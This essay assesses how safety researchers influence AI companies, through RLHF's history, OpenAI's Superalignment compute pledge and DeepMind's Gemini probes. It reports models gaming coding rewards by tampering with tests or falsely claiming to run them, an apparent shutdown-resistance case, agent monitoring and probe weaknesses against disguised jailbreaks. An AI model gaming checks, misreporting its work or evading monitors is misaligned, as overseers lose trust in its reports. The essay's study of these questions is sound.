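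The main objection is that useful safety work speeds up AI, since better products help pay for more powerful models. That leaves less time to solve the problems that RLHF doesn't. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks good safety work usually improves capabilities a little. If he's right, the objection applies to most of what a product team would agree to fund. Some researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said their field's mistakes included supporting the leading AI companies and the race that resulted, though the interviewees didn't all agree on what the mistakes were.

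Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. His main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

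The two positions were closer than they sounded. The critic thought total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, and that would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight of them. These estimates rest on other guesses, and they leave out much of the critic's main worry, that ChatGPT drew Google and Microsoft into a race and would make regulation harder.

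### Timing, and what others would have built

The timing partly supports Christiano. InstructGPT models were the default for developers for ten months before ChatGPT, and there was no boom in that time. ChatGPT was free, open to anyone, and conversational. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. It seems to have grown so fast because a good interface reached a public that hadn't noticed how capable the models had become.

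But the models that developers used for much of 2022 hadn't been through the whole procedure. Commenters on the essay pointed out that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating the answers that reviewers rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, added reinforcement learning against a reward model and came out only days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest, and some of it may have come from changes to the training data. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of a product without RLHF, since it behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. His example rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. A reply in the thread argued that Microsoft had just done the training badly, because other models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Bing's did. One commenter suggested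 that RLHF might matter less for producing good answers than for preventing terrible ones. That seems plausible, and it would make RLHF more valuable to a nervous company than average quality scores suggest.

Someone else might have developed the method, since the idea was already around. Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012, and that their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks. By 2021 other researchers were training language models to follow instructions using collections of academic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. The academic tasks were mostly things like classification, while customers wanted stories and ideas. A company with paying customers would probably have noticed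 that mismatch before long.

The critic replied that nobody had done it except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. This overlooks Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and described in September 2022. But Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI by then, helped lead that work. So the early adopters were largely the same circle of people. A reasonable guess is that without them, companies would have reached something like RLHF a year or two later.

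Another commenter argued that the work either made no difference, because others would have built RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but the point also limits his defence. If the researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they added a year of commercial benefit as well as a year of safety benefit, so arguing that others would have built it anyway reduces both.

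Companies appear to have made better use of the extra time than safety researchers did. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but later said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. Companies could sell a chatbot without waiting for larger models. The argument against RLHF that Christiano found most compelling was that safety researchers could have let somebody else build it and worked on other things in the meantime.

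Christiano also thought the case against safety-motivated people's work on training language models was stronger than the case against RLHF itself, but the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Dario Amodei, who co-authored the 2017 paper, led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then co-founded Anthropic, has said the models were scaled up because smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, a safety project helped motivate the much larger acceleration that came from scale.

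### Whether it hid deeper problems

A different criticism is that RLHF makes models look safer than they are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* describes this as "capabilities capture", in which a method meant as a stepping stone to sturdier techniques becomes better known for making models capable. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* attacks people who take RLHF's success as proof that alignment is tractable. A model that does more things people like hasn't necessarily acquired anything like their values. A commenter replied that Christiano and his colleagues probably never meant RLHF to solve that problem. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* passes on a distinction between RLHF as ChatGPT uses it, which isn't sufficient for alignment, and RLHF as a component of something larger, which might be useful.

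Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the underlying problems, and that companies without it would hide the same symptoms with cruder tricks. This is convincing about research but less so about budgets, because once a model no longer shows embarrassing problems, it is harder to persuade anyone who isn't already worried to spend more on those that might remain.

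### Post-training since then

By 2025, human comparisons were only one part of post-training. Companies were also using AI models to grade answers against written principles, and running reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers and code with tests. Training on checkable problems taught models to reason at length, and it costs far more than the small addition that Ouyang and colleagues described. Post-training teams now have much larger budgets than Christiano's team did, but much of that money pays directly for more capable models, so the acceleration objection applies more strongly to a researcher who joins one today.

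Checkable problems also bring back the egg-scrambling problem in a form that customers notice. A model that earns reward when its code passes the tests can learn to tamper with the tests, or to falsely claim it ran them. The imagined researcher took much the same complaint to her team lead, and her company has a commercial reason to fix it. But the easiest fix may be to penalise the cheating that graders catch, and a model can respond by cheating in ways they don't catch. The complaints would then stop for a while, but the people trying to supervise more capable systems would be worse off.

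## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised to use a fifth of the compute it then had for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The main recipient was to be Superalignment, a new team dedicated to risk, with no product to improve. The case is therefore only a comparison for someone considering a product job. It shows what happened when a company's leaders publicly promised a specific amount of a resource instead of letting staff draw it quietly from a product budget. If such promises reliably moved compute, a worried researcher might do better to campaign for one than to join a post-training team and argue for deception tests.

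### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI put Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its alignment team, in charge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to help align more powerful systems. Before trusting this system, they wanted to search it for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. They also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether their tests caught them.

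OpenAI's announcement worded the pledge in two ways. It opened by saying the company was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the compute belonged to the team. Later, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, calling the new team its chief bet in basic research but saying it expected many other teams to contribute.

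The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. Many people missed this. The South China Morning Post ran a headline saying the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike also left out the qualifier in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

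Worried staff seem to have been part of the reason for the promise. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in an April 2026 New Yorker article, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked of endowing a prize before he switched to the idea of an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Leike told them the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". This resembles Shlegeris's case of a company making concessions to keep valuable employees, and suggests that safety-minded staff can extract a very large promise without asking for it team by team.

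Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. Spread evenly over four years, a billion dollars is $250 million a year, close to the $275 million that the whole AI safety field might have cost in 2025 under the rough assumptions used earlier. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed.

### What the team received

Superalignment lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024), then reported accounts of the team's compute from half a dozen people familiar with the team. All of them spoke anonymously, saying they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time,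 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

OpenAI set each team's compute every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects that came up in between. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment never got close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute stock, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

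One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

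Leike described part of this on the record. When he resigned, he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. His remarks are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show how large it was because he gave no percentage.

In a public response, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They favoured rigorous testing and tight feedback on the models under development, which Kahn took to mean much less emphasis on theoretical work about future systems. This strategy differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier and is much more closely tied to the needs of the next product, though it is defensible and some people worried about catastrophe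 would agree with it.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, staff rebelled, and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on one sponsor, and it shrank or stalled when he fell out with the chief executive. If the other source is right, even a co-founder who sat on the board couldn't get the company to deliver what it had announced under his name.

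Farrow and Marantz later reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, the denial directly follows the claim about hardware, and it is unclear whether OpenAI also disputes the percentage.

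These four people are also unnamed, and some of them may have spoken to Kahn too, so the two reports may not be fully independent. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to a share of chips or of computing power. If an old chip did a third of the work of a new one, 2% of the chips would provide only about 0.7% of the computing power. Still, the two reports agree on the main point, Leike's public statement fits them, and no published figure from OpenAI contradicts them. It is reasonable to believe that the team got a small fraction of what most people thought OpenAI had promised.

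A public pledge and a famous sponsor seem to have given Superalignment modestly more compute per person than it would have had with neither. Shah guessed that the ten powerless employees in Shlegeris's scenario would get 0.3% of their company's compute, or 0.03% each. If the reported range is right, Superalignment's 25 or so members had 0.04% to 0.08% each. The comparison is loose because the companies differ in size.

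### Which work the pledge covered

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it wasn't going to, what the real percentage was (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Their wording left out the pledge's limit to compute secured by July 2023.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the senators at the end of the month. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources toward safety-related research over multiple years. The company also said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts throughout OpenAI, not just one team. It did not tell the senators what percentage was currently going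 to safety. The next day, Altman wrote in a post carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work in every part of the company.

OpenAI's 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, a much narrower category than safety. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks. Those efforts would presumably count as safety work under Altman's version, which also changed the four years to "multiple years".

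One critic initially called OpenAI's reply gaslighting, because everyone the critic knew of, including people at OpenAI, had taken the compute to be for Superalignment. After rereading the announcement, the critic conceded that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem rather than the team, but still thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the commitment by refusing the team compute and never giving it a plan for when more would come. thezvi, who is angrier, argues that OpenAI made a promise that was its own idea, benefited when people relied on it, and then told them it had never been realistic.

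The critic's revised reading fits the text best. Under it, OpenAI could give some of the compute to other teams if they were working on how to align systems much smarter than people, but it couldn't count compute used for a filter that stops ChatGPT producing hate speech. Neither Kahn's sources nor Farrow and Marantz's excerpts describe another OpenAI team that received the missing compute for superintelligence alignment, though outsiders couldn't easily tell if one had.

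Altman's wording would make it very easy to relabel existing work as safety work. A company that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on every conversation and tests each release could call all of that safety. It might already spend a substantial share of its 2023 compute this way, and could then meet the pledge without reallocating any. Even the ordinary work of a risk-motivated researcher on a product team might count toward it.

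### A fixed amount in a growing company

Even with agreement about which work counted, the pledge could mean very different amounts of computing. One reading is that OpenAI would use, over four years, 20% of the computing its July 2023 stock of machines could do in one year. Spread evenly, that is 5% of the stock's annual capacity each year. Another reading is that OpenAI would reserve a fifth of those machines for this work for all four years, which is 20% of that capacity each year.

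The table assumes that the company's total compute triples each year, from C to 3C, 9C and 27C. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* lists later commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. These totals show that growth has been very fast, but they don't give a yearly rate. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, which makes tripling plausible for a company of this kind. The back-loaded column follows the pattern that one of Kahn's sources feared, with 1% of C in each of the first three years and the remaining 17% in the last.

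| Year | Company compute | 0.05C used each year | 0.2C held throughout | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 3C | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 9C | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 40C | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

A newspaper reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have expected 8C over the four years. The least generous readings give 0.2C in total, one-fortieth as much. Slower growth would reduce the decline but not prevent it. If compute only doubled each year, the even allocation would still fall to 0.6% of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year.

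"Secured" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI may have signed contracts by July 2023 for chips that it would receive later. If those chips counted, C would be larger than the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the time, and some of the later growth would fall within the pledge. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it had secured.

Superalignment reportedly received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. On the tripling assumption, the company's compute was between C and 3C during the team's ten months, so the team's share was between 0.01C and 0.06C a year. Spreading the pledge evenly would have required 0.05C a year, which OpenAI was meeting at the top of that range but only a fifth of which it was providing at the bottom. If the pledge meant holding 0.2C throughout, the team got less than a third of what it was due even at the top of the range.

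OpenAI could therefore have defended itself on the pledge's literal wording, but Murati doesn't seem to have done so. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had thought the company owed 0.05C a year and was providing roughly that, she would more naturally have told him so. Her reported answer suggests that people inside OpenAI understood the promise to be much bigger.

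The Superalignment team asked for more compute than it got, so its capacity to use chips wasn't what limited it. There is still a respectable case for spending the compute late, because the team's plan called for vast amounts only once it had an automated researcher to run, and 25 people may not have been able to use a fifth of a large company's chips in their first year. But delay is harmful to research that has to be ready before the systems it is meant to control.

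The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has missed the literal target. If compute grows as the table assumes, OpenAI could supply the entire 0.2C in the final year with about 0.7% of that year's capacity, a small share for a pledge that sounded extravagant in 2023. Researchers using it would also have to study models trained with far more compute than anyone used in 2023.

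### What came out in court

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which he claimed that the company's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves, went to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the massive computing power that AI development requires. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

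According to the same report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* says that she left after the company disbanded two safety teams. Kahn reported Superalignment's closure in May 2024, within days of the event, so his date is more reliable than a court reporter's summary of testimony two years later. Campbell's team was one of several that OpenAI closed later.

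Her evidence supports the general complaint that commercial work was displacing safety work, but the press accounts contain nothing from her about the 20%. The trial was also a poor place to settle the matter. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury found for OpenAI's side, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the verdict doesn't show how many chips Superalignment had.

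### What a checkable pledge needs

Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI kept its pledge, and the Superalignment team couldn't tell at the time either. A pledge that people could check would specify the total compute that the 20% is a share of, a schedule, who is responsible for delivering it, an audit, and a consequence for missing it. OpenAI's pledge only partly specified the total and included none of the rest.

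If OpenAI had instead promised Superalignment 5% of the computing power available for research each quarter, adjusted for chip quality, growth would not have shrunk the team's share, and old hardware would have counted for less. OpenAI already budgeted by the quarter, so a shortfall would have been visible by the end of 2023, when Sutskever was still around or had only just gone.

The person responsible for a compute pledge must have the authority to allocate chips, and the pledge should bind that person's successors. Leike and Sutskever were responsible for the research, but other executives controlled the allocation. Someone on the team receiving the compute also needs a recognised right to complain. Farrow and Marantz report that Leike complained to an executive who, according to Kahn's sources, was among those refusing his team's requests.

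An audit shouldn't be technically difficult, since a company that allocates scarce chips among its teams has to keep some record of who gets them. It is harder to let an outsider see the records and decide which projects count. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their evaluations require. He welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. The assessors' job is to examine alignment and safeguards, and compute budgets aren't on the list of what they may see, though a similar arrangement could cover them.

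The hardest part of a compute pledge to secure is a consequence for breaking it. Superalignment's members could see that the chips weren't arriving, which is the advantage Shlegeris attributes to employees who bargain from inside, but they had no way to enforce the deal. Their main threat was to resign, and when their leaders did, the company dissolved the team. The senators could ask questions, but a vague answer did OpenAI little harm. A stronger pledge might require the company to make up any shortfall in the next quarter, before it allocates any chips to its next big training run.

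A company can also tie consequences to results without changing its budget. In its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. This approach would avoid disputes over the denominator of a compute pledge, but someone would have to decide what counts as "sufficient."

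Small promises of money are much easier to check. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes a February 2026 pledge of a fixed sum to a named recipient, The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. If the money hadn't arrived, the recipient would know and could say so. But the grant is less than 1% of the billion dollars that the Superalignment pledge might have been worth.

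There is probably a reason for that gap. A company that expects someone to hold it to a number will choose a smaller one, and some people who care about safety, Shah among them, object to binding commitments for their own reasons. If OpenAI's leaders had needed to write down a schedule and a penalty, they might have refused 20% but agreed to 2%. If the reported figures are right, 2% would have given Superalignment at least as much compute as it got, and the team would still have had a claim to it after Sutskever left.

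## Google DeepMind: getting safety work into Gemini

OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team compute, but the team couldn't get the chips. Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, describe a slower way to influence a company, in which staff persuade busy colleagues to accept one change at a time to Gemini, Google's main AI model. Shah heads the AGI safety and alignment team, and Nanda runs a team that studies what goes on inside models. Both are dedicated risk teams, so this case is also a comparison, though a close one, because much of their work reaches users only if product staff build it in.

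Both men are describing their own employer. Shah stressed to 80,000 Hours that his opinions weren't Google's, and he acknowledges that the company did some things late. But both men would probably have left if they had thought the job was pointless, and people who did leave for that reason aren't giving these interviews.

### Who works on what

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025, Shah's manager was Anca Dragan, who had started as head of safety and become co-lead of Gemini post-training. She was therefore involved in both long-term safety and the training of the product. This is the most encouraging fact in the case for anyone considering a product job, because a safety leader had reached a post with real power over the model. Shah says Dragan has a lot of influence, but he gives no example of chips or staff that she moved toward catastrophic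 risk.

Work on present-day safety includes testing before every launch whether Gemini will help write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah says Google won't launch a model that does badly enough on these tests. His team looks further ahead. It tests for dangerous capabilities, writes the frontier safety report that accompanies a new model, and studies how people might lose control of future systems. Other teams do some of this too. A separate group tests how persuasive Gemini is, and in late 2025 the security team was hiring engineers to guard against the company's own AI agents.

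The tests for dangerous capabilities are less closely tied to the launch date. Google sets its thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so a test of the previous model, or a test run a month earlier, can cover the new model if the result leaves enough margin. Shah argues that tying these tests to a launch encourages staff to make them quick, because nobody wants to delay a release. He makes an exception for tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, which a small change in post-training can alter a great deal. His argument is sensible if capabilities grow smoothly, but it means that tests for everyday harms affect the release schedule more directly than tests for catastrophic ones.

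### How a change reaches the model

Suppose the team finds that Gemini sometimes hides its mistakes from users. The obvious fix is to add examples of honest behaviour to the post-training data. That is one of the easier changes to propose, but it has to work within a single set of weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a single serving system. The same model has to follow instructions, speak many languages, refuse dangerous requests and run fast. Shah thinks there are probably about 100 such requirements, and a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly make others worse. If the honesty data makes Gemini worse at something unrelated, the team may have to drop the data.

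This slows everything down because small risks to many requirements add up. If a change had an independent 1% chance of noticeably harming each of 100 requirements, it would have a 63% chance of harming at least one. Real requirements aren't independent, and nobody outside Google knows the true odds. But checking for side effects could easily take longer than writing the fix, and if several changes go in together, someone has to work out which one caused the harm. Shah says the company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time.

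His team can't insist on any of them. If he thinks a model shouldn't launch, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she takes the recommendation a step higher. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could overrule them both. Shah dislikes being asked whether his team has a veto, because the question implies that safety staff and the company are opponents. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need.

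He also thinks that outsiders should think of AI companies as apathetic rather than adversarial. He means that everyone is busy and the model is fragile, so nobody acts on a vague request. He doesn't mean that the companies literally don't care, since DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team for years without having to. A proposal has a chance if it specifies exactly what to do and shows that the change won't hurt the other requirements, whereas an adversary would reject even that. However, this theory covers only measures that require little sacrifice. It doesn't predict what happens when a safeguard would delay Google by a month or make it give up a popular feature, and those are the cases in which people worried about catastrophe most fear that a company will be adversarial.

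Filters outside the model are much easier to change. They check what goes into or comes out of Gemini, so staff can target a particular kind of prompt without retraining anything. A filter can block a request for malware but can't make the model honest. Some protections against loss of control also operate outside the model's weights. Shah wants Google to treat its AI agents as untrusted insiders. Each agent would have its own identity and few permissions, and would have to justify in writing any further permission it requests. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning and send anything suspicious to a person. He expects this approach, which draws a good deal on work by Redwood Research, to provide the main argument in the medium term that Gemini is safe to use inside the company.

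If a release has room for only a few safety changes, an employee who gets her deception fix included may displace a colleague's fix for something else. Her contribution is then the difference in value between the two fixes, which could be small. She would add more by increasing the number of changes the company can manage. This fits Shah's account of whom his team needs. He says the team has plenty of ideas, and that over the past year or two it has increasingly wanted people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", with more emphasis on software engineering and less on writing research papers. Good judgement still matters, because somebody has to build tests that show whether a change worked.

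### Would Google have done it anyway?

Nanda used to doubt that a safety team could have much effect. He rarely trades stocks because someone else has probably already taken any easy profit, and he reasoned about companies the same way. He assumed that somebody at the company would already be doing any safety measure that made money, and that nobody would allow one that didn't.

By July 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin, he thought this was badly wrong. "These companies are not efficient markets internally," he said. Many people in a stock market work full-time to find mispriced shares, and even there, experts at hedge funds sometimes beat everyone else. Companies generally employ nobody to look across the whole business for missed opportunities, especially opportunities to improve safety. Machine-learning engineers also tend to fix the problems in front of them and distrust predictions about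 later ones. Nanda considers that reasonable in many settings, but it leaves many useful things undone even though nobody would object to them.

Wiblin raised the problem of additionality, which is that if safety work improves a company's product, the company will pay for it whether or not a safety researcher is there. The objection applies to Nanda more than to most, because he thinks good safety work usually improves capabilities too.

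Nanda accepted that a company will try to fix a problem once it becomes pressing, but he argued that the fix will be hurried and shallow. Staff will have no time for unproven methods, even if some would work better. The standard safety fix is to add training data that corrects the behaviour, which often works. He thinks it would fail for deception, so he wants other tools, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, to be ready and respected before they are urgently needed.

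His reply makes two claims: that the safety team gets work done sooner, and that the work is better. Suppose a monitor will be useful for four years, and Google would have built the same one a year later without its safety team. Then only a quarter of the benefit is additional. If the monitor Google built a year later would also have been half as good, the team can claim half the benefit of the remaining three years too, which brings its share to 62.5%. So most of the case for additionality rests on the claim that companies in a hurry choose worse methods, which is hard to check from outside.

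Google's record on jailbreaks supports the claim about time. Outsiders used to cite jailbreaks as proof that companies couldn't control their models. Shah says that at Google "we hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because the models weren't yet capable enough for misuse to worry the company. Google is trying now, which fits Nanda's description of a company that starts work when a problem arrives. But more capable models caused the change, and Shah doesn't suggest that a safety researcher had been pleading for an earlier start. He also recalls that DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4. If that is typical, staff have little control over when a company begins to care about safety, but more control over what work is ready by then.

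Ordinary researchers also do little of the persuading. In Nanda's account, a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, and everyone else supplies them with evidence that a technique works, a more efficient version of it, or finished code, which is far easier to accept than a request to write some. The senior people also need to be believed. Nanda told Wiblin about a case in which a model appeared to resist being shut down. Nanda's colleague read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths problems it had been given. When the model was told that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. Nanda wants his team to tell decision-makers when a frightening demonstration is not a real cause for alarm, so that they will take the team's warnings seriously.

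This changes what a new recruit can expect to achieve. If Dragan wins an argument using a colleague's experiment and an engineer's code, each of the three is responsible for only part of the result.

### Probes: from research to the product

One piece of this work has gone into Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes a low-compute way to detect people trying to use the model for cyberattacks. Shah and Nanda were co-authors.

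As a language model processes a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one). The activations carry information the model has extracted from the text, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing from them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes help against jailbreaks because, in his team's experiments, a jailbroken model's activations often still indicated that a request was harmful, even though the model went on to help. A probe could therefore detect harmful requests that the model's training had failed to make it refuse.

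The simplest kind of probe multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w, then averages over the prompt:

score = average over all tokens of (w · x) + b

Here b is a constant, and the system flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Averaging works badly on long prompts. A harmful request of 90 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of innocent code gets only one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, and the simple probe missed 99% of long attacks. Looking only for the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a stray high score. One probe of that type caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a version for further tests that takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless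 long prompts. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

Checking every prompt with a second language model instead could double the cost of running Gemini if that model is about as capable. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier because it uses numbers that Gemini has already computed. Its accuracy was similar, with a combined error score of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The two methods can also be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the doubtful ones to Flash. One such arrangement beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

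The combined score weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. There is a good reason for this, though it may look like a product team's priorities. On short prompts, the chosen probe missed 8.6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million prompts, the probe would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A commercial product couldn't keep a tool that blocked all of those users, so the second check, which takes little compute, matters as much as the probe.

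Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. Most of what Google redirected was engineering time. The paper has seven authors, but its acknowledgements name 15 people from a separate group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, who worked on adding probes to the live product. That headcount is a useful indication of how much work it takes to implement a simple idea, though it doesn't show how many hours each person gave or who persuaded the group to do it.

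Google might well have done this without its safety team. Researchers at Anthropic had published work on cheap probes for the same purpose in 2025, Nanda was already praising it that July, and Google had a strong financial reason to copy it. The solution for long prompts seems less likely to have happened without the team, because Gemini accepts unusually long prompts and a probe copied from Anthropic might have failed on them. The probes' value also depends on what Google would otherwise have done. If it would have paid for a language model to read everything, the probes mainly saved money, but if it would have decided that monitoring all traffic was too expensive, they made the monitoring possible. A fair guess is that the researchers brought a decent system forward by some months and made it better, which is roughly what Nanda claims for such work, though on a modest scale.

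The deployed probes prevent misuse, some of which could be catastrophic, such as an attack on a power grid. But the test set also includes requests as ordinary as how to carry out a common database attack. The probes are weakest against the attackers who matter most for catastrophic risk. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests inside stories, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

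The probes don't yet address loss of control, because they detect harmful requests in users' prompts rather than bad intentions in the model. Nanda hopes that probes can eventually detect deception or sabotage too. Google has now connected Gemini's activations to its live monitoring, and Shah says changes that link a model's internals to other parts of the system are especially hard to get built because they involve so many teams. A deception probe could probably use the same connection. If somebody builds one that works, the connection may turn out to be the project's main contribution to reducing catastrophic risk.

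### Shah's case against binding commitments

Because this kind of influence is slow and informal, outsiders often ask companies to make binding commitments instead. Shah opposes this, partly because researchers change their minds. A few years ago, many of them wanted to add writing about AI alignment to a model's initial training data so that the model could help with alignment research. Now they would rather remove it, because a model might learn from it to imitate malicious AIs or evade safeguards. A company that had promised to add the data would be stuck with a bad policy.

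Shah also thinks companies get out of their commitments. Anthropic, for example, used the word "commit" freely in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and later softened many of those passages. Shah approves of the softening and thinks the strong language was the mistake. He trusts Google's statements more than its rivals' because Google is, in his word, "paranoid" about promising anything.

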